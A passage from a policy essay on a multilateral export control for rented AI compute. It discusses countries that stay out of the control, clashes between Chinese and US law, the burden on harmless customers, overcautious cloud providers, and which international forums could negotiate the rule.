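
Moving a large run to another cloud is harder, and the coalition would need only the countries with large clusters to rent. But that group can change within a few years. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and another country with cheap land and power could try to attract similar investment by staying out.

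The United States could press countries to join a common control by refusing chips to those that stay out. It already warns that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may impose wider trade restrictions on them. Such pressure could bring in a reluctant government, but one that joins under threat may enforce the control weakly.

### Conflicting laws

A data centre operator could also face conflicting demands from two governments. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed the Commerce Ministry to order companies not to comply with foreign rules it considers unjustified. Chinese companies can also sue companies that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. If a Malaysian operator cut off ByteDance because of an American rule, ByteDance might seek damages in a Chinese court. The operator could perhaps ignore the judgment if it had no property or business in China, but not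 if it depended on Chinese customers.

A common control would partly solve this problem. If Malaysia itself required the licence, the operator would be obeying the law of the country where it works, and the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction would be much weaker. China would then direct its anger at Malaysia's government instead of the operator. That may be worse for Malaysia, which trades heavily with both China and the United States. It is probably one reason Malaysia would rather have companies comply with an American rule than pass its own.

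### Harmless customers

A size licence would cover many customers who pose no danger. A customer reaches the sample threshold by renting about 160 H100s for a year, which would cost around $2.2 million at Tencent's apparent rate. Drug companies, carmakers, film studios and weather services can all spend that much. If each had to wait a month for approval, the control would do real damage, and officials would spend most of their time on applications they were always going to grant.

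Governments could reduce the burden by giving a general licence to customers headquartered in participating countries, or by raising the threshold. A general licence would bring the clause closer to section 744.24, because most cases would then depend on where the customer is headquartered. It would also give countries a reason to join, since their companies could then rent compute without individual licences. A higher threshold would treat all customers alike, which Malaysia might prefer, but it would let through runs like the one in the example.

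The main burden of the weapons catch-all would be too much caution by providers. After the October 2022 notice on chip plants, ASML told its American staff not to serve any customers in China. Cloud providers might similarly refuse all biology customers from certain countries if the clause referred only to work that "may contribute" to weapons. Governments could limit this by promising not to punish a provider that asked for a ruling and waited for the answer, and by answering within a few days.

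### Who could agree on it?

The existing groups are poor places to negotiate a control on commercial rentals. Russia can block changes in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and both Russia and China take part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Neither group's decisions are legally binding on its members, and according to the IAEA document, the Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licences. Each government applies the guidelines through its own law.

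Consensus is slow even when members want the same thing. The nuclear suppliers first met in 1975, after a nuclear test in 1974 showed that countries could misuse peaceful technology. They published their first guidelines in 1978, were inactive until 1991, and added a catch-all control on unlisted items only in 2004. If governments took 29 years to agree on a rule for compute, the technology they set out to regulate would no longer be in use.

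Membership also matches the rental trade poorly. None of the five countries that the November 2026 rule identifies as diversion risks belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and only Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Governments outside the group can declare that they will follow its guidelines by writing to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar option for compute would suit Singapore, which wants to keep its reputation and its access to chips. But nobody checks whether a country keeps to such a declaration, so suppliers would probably want inspections or data before relying on one.

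Governments would also have to agree on what they were controlling. States already differ in how they apply export controls to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading, as SIPRI found when it studied spyware sold this way. Two countries could adopt the same wording on compute and still disagree about whether it covers a managed platform. The definition in the EU's sanctions against Russia would be a reasonable starting point.

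The weapons catch-all has the best chance of being adopted. It names no country as the customer if governments leave out the part about armed forces, and it would implement a duty they all already have under Resolution 1540. The Australia Group is the natural place to start for chemical and biological weapons. It coordinates controls on their ingredients and equipment, and neither Russia nor China is a member. Its members could adopt the clause first and then invite host countries to copy it.

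A size licence would need a separate arrangement among the United States, Japan, the main European hosts and at least Malaysia and Singapore. The United States would have to give something in return. An obvious offer to Singapore would be equal treatment for local and American cloud companies. Malaysia has already said it needs a list of the companies that import the chips.
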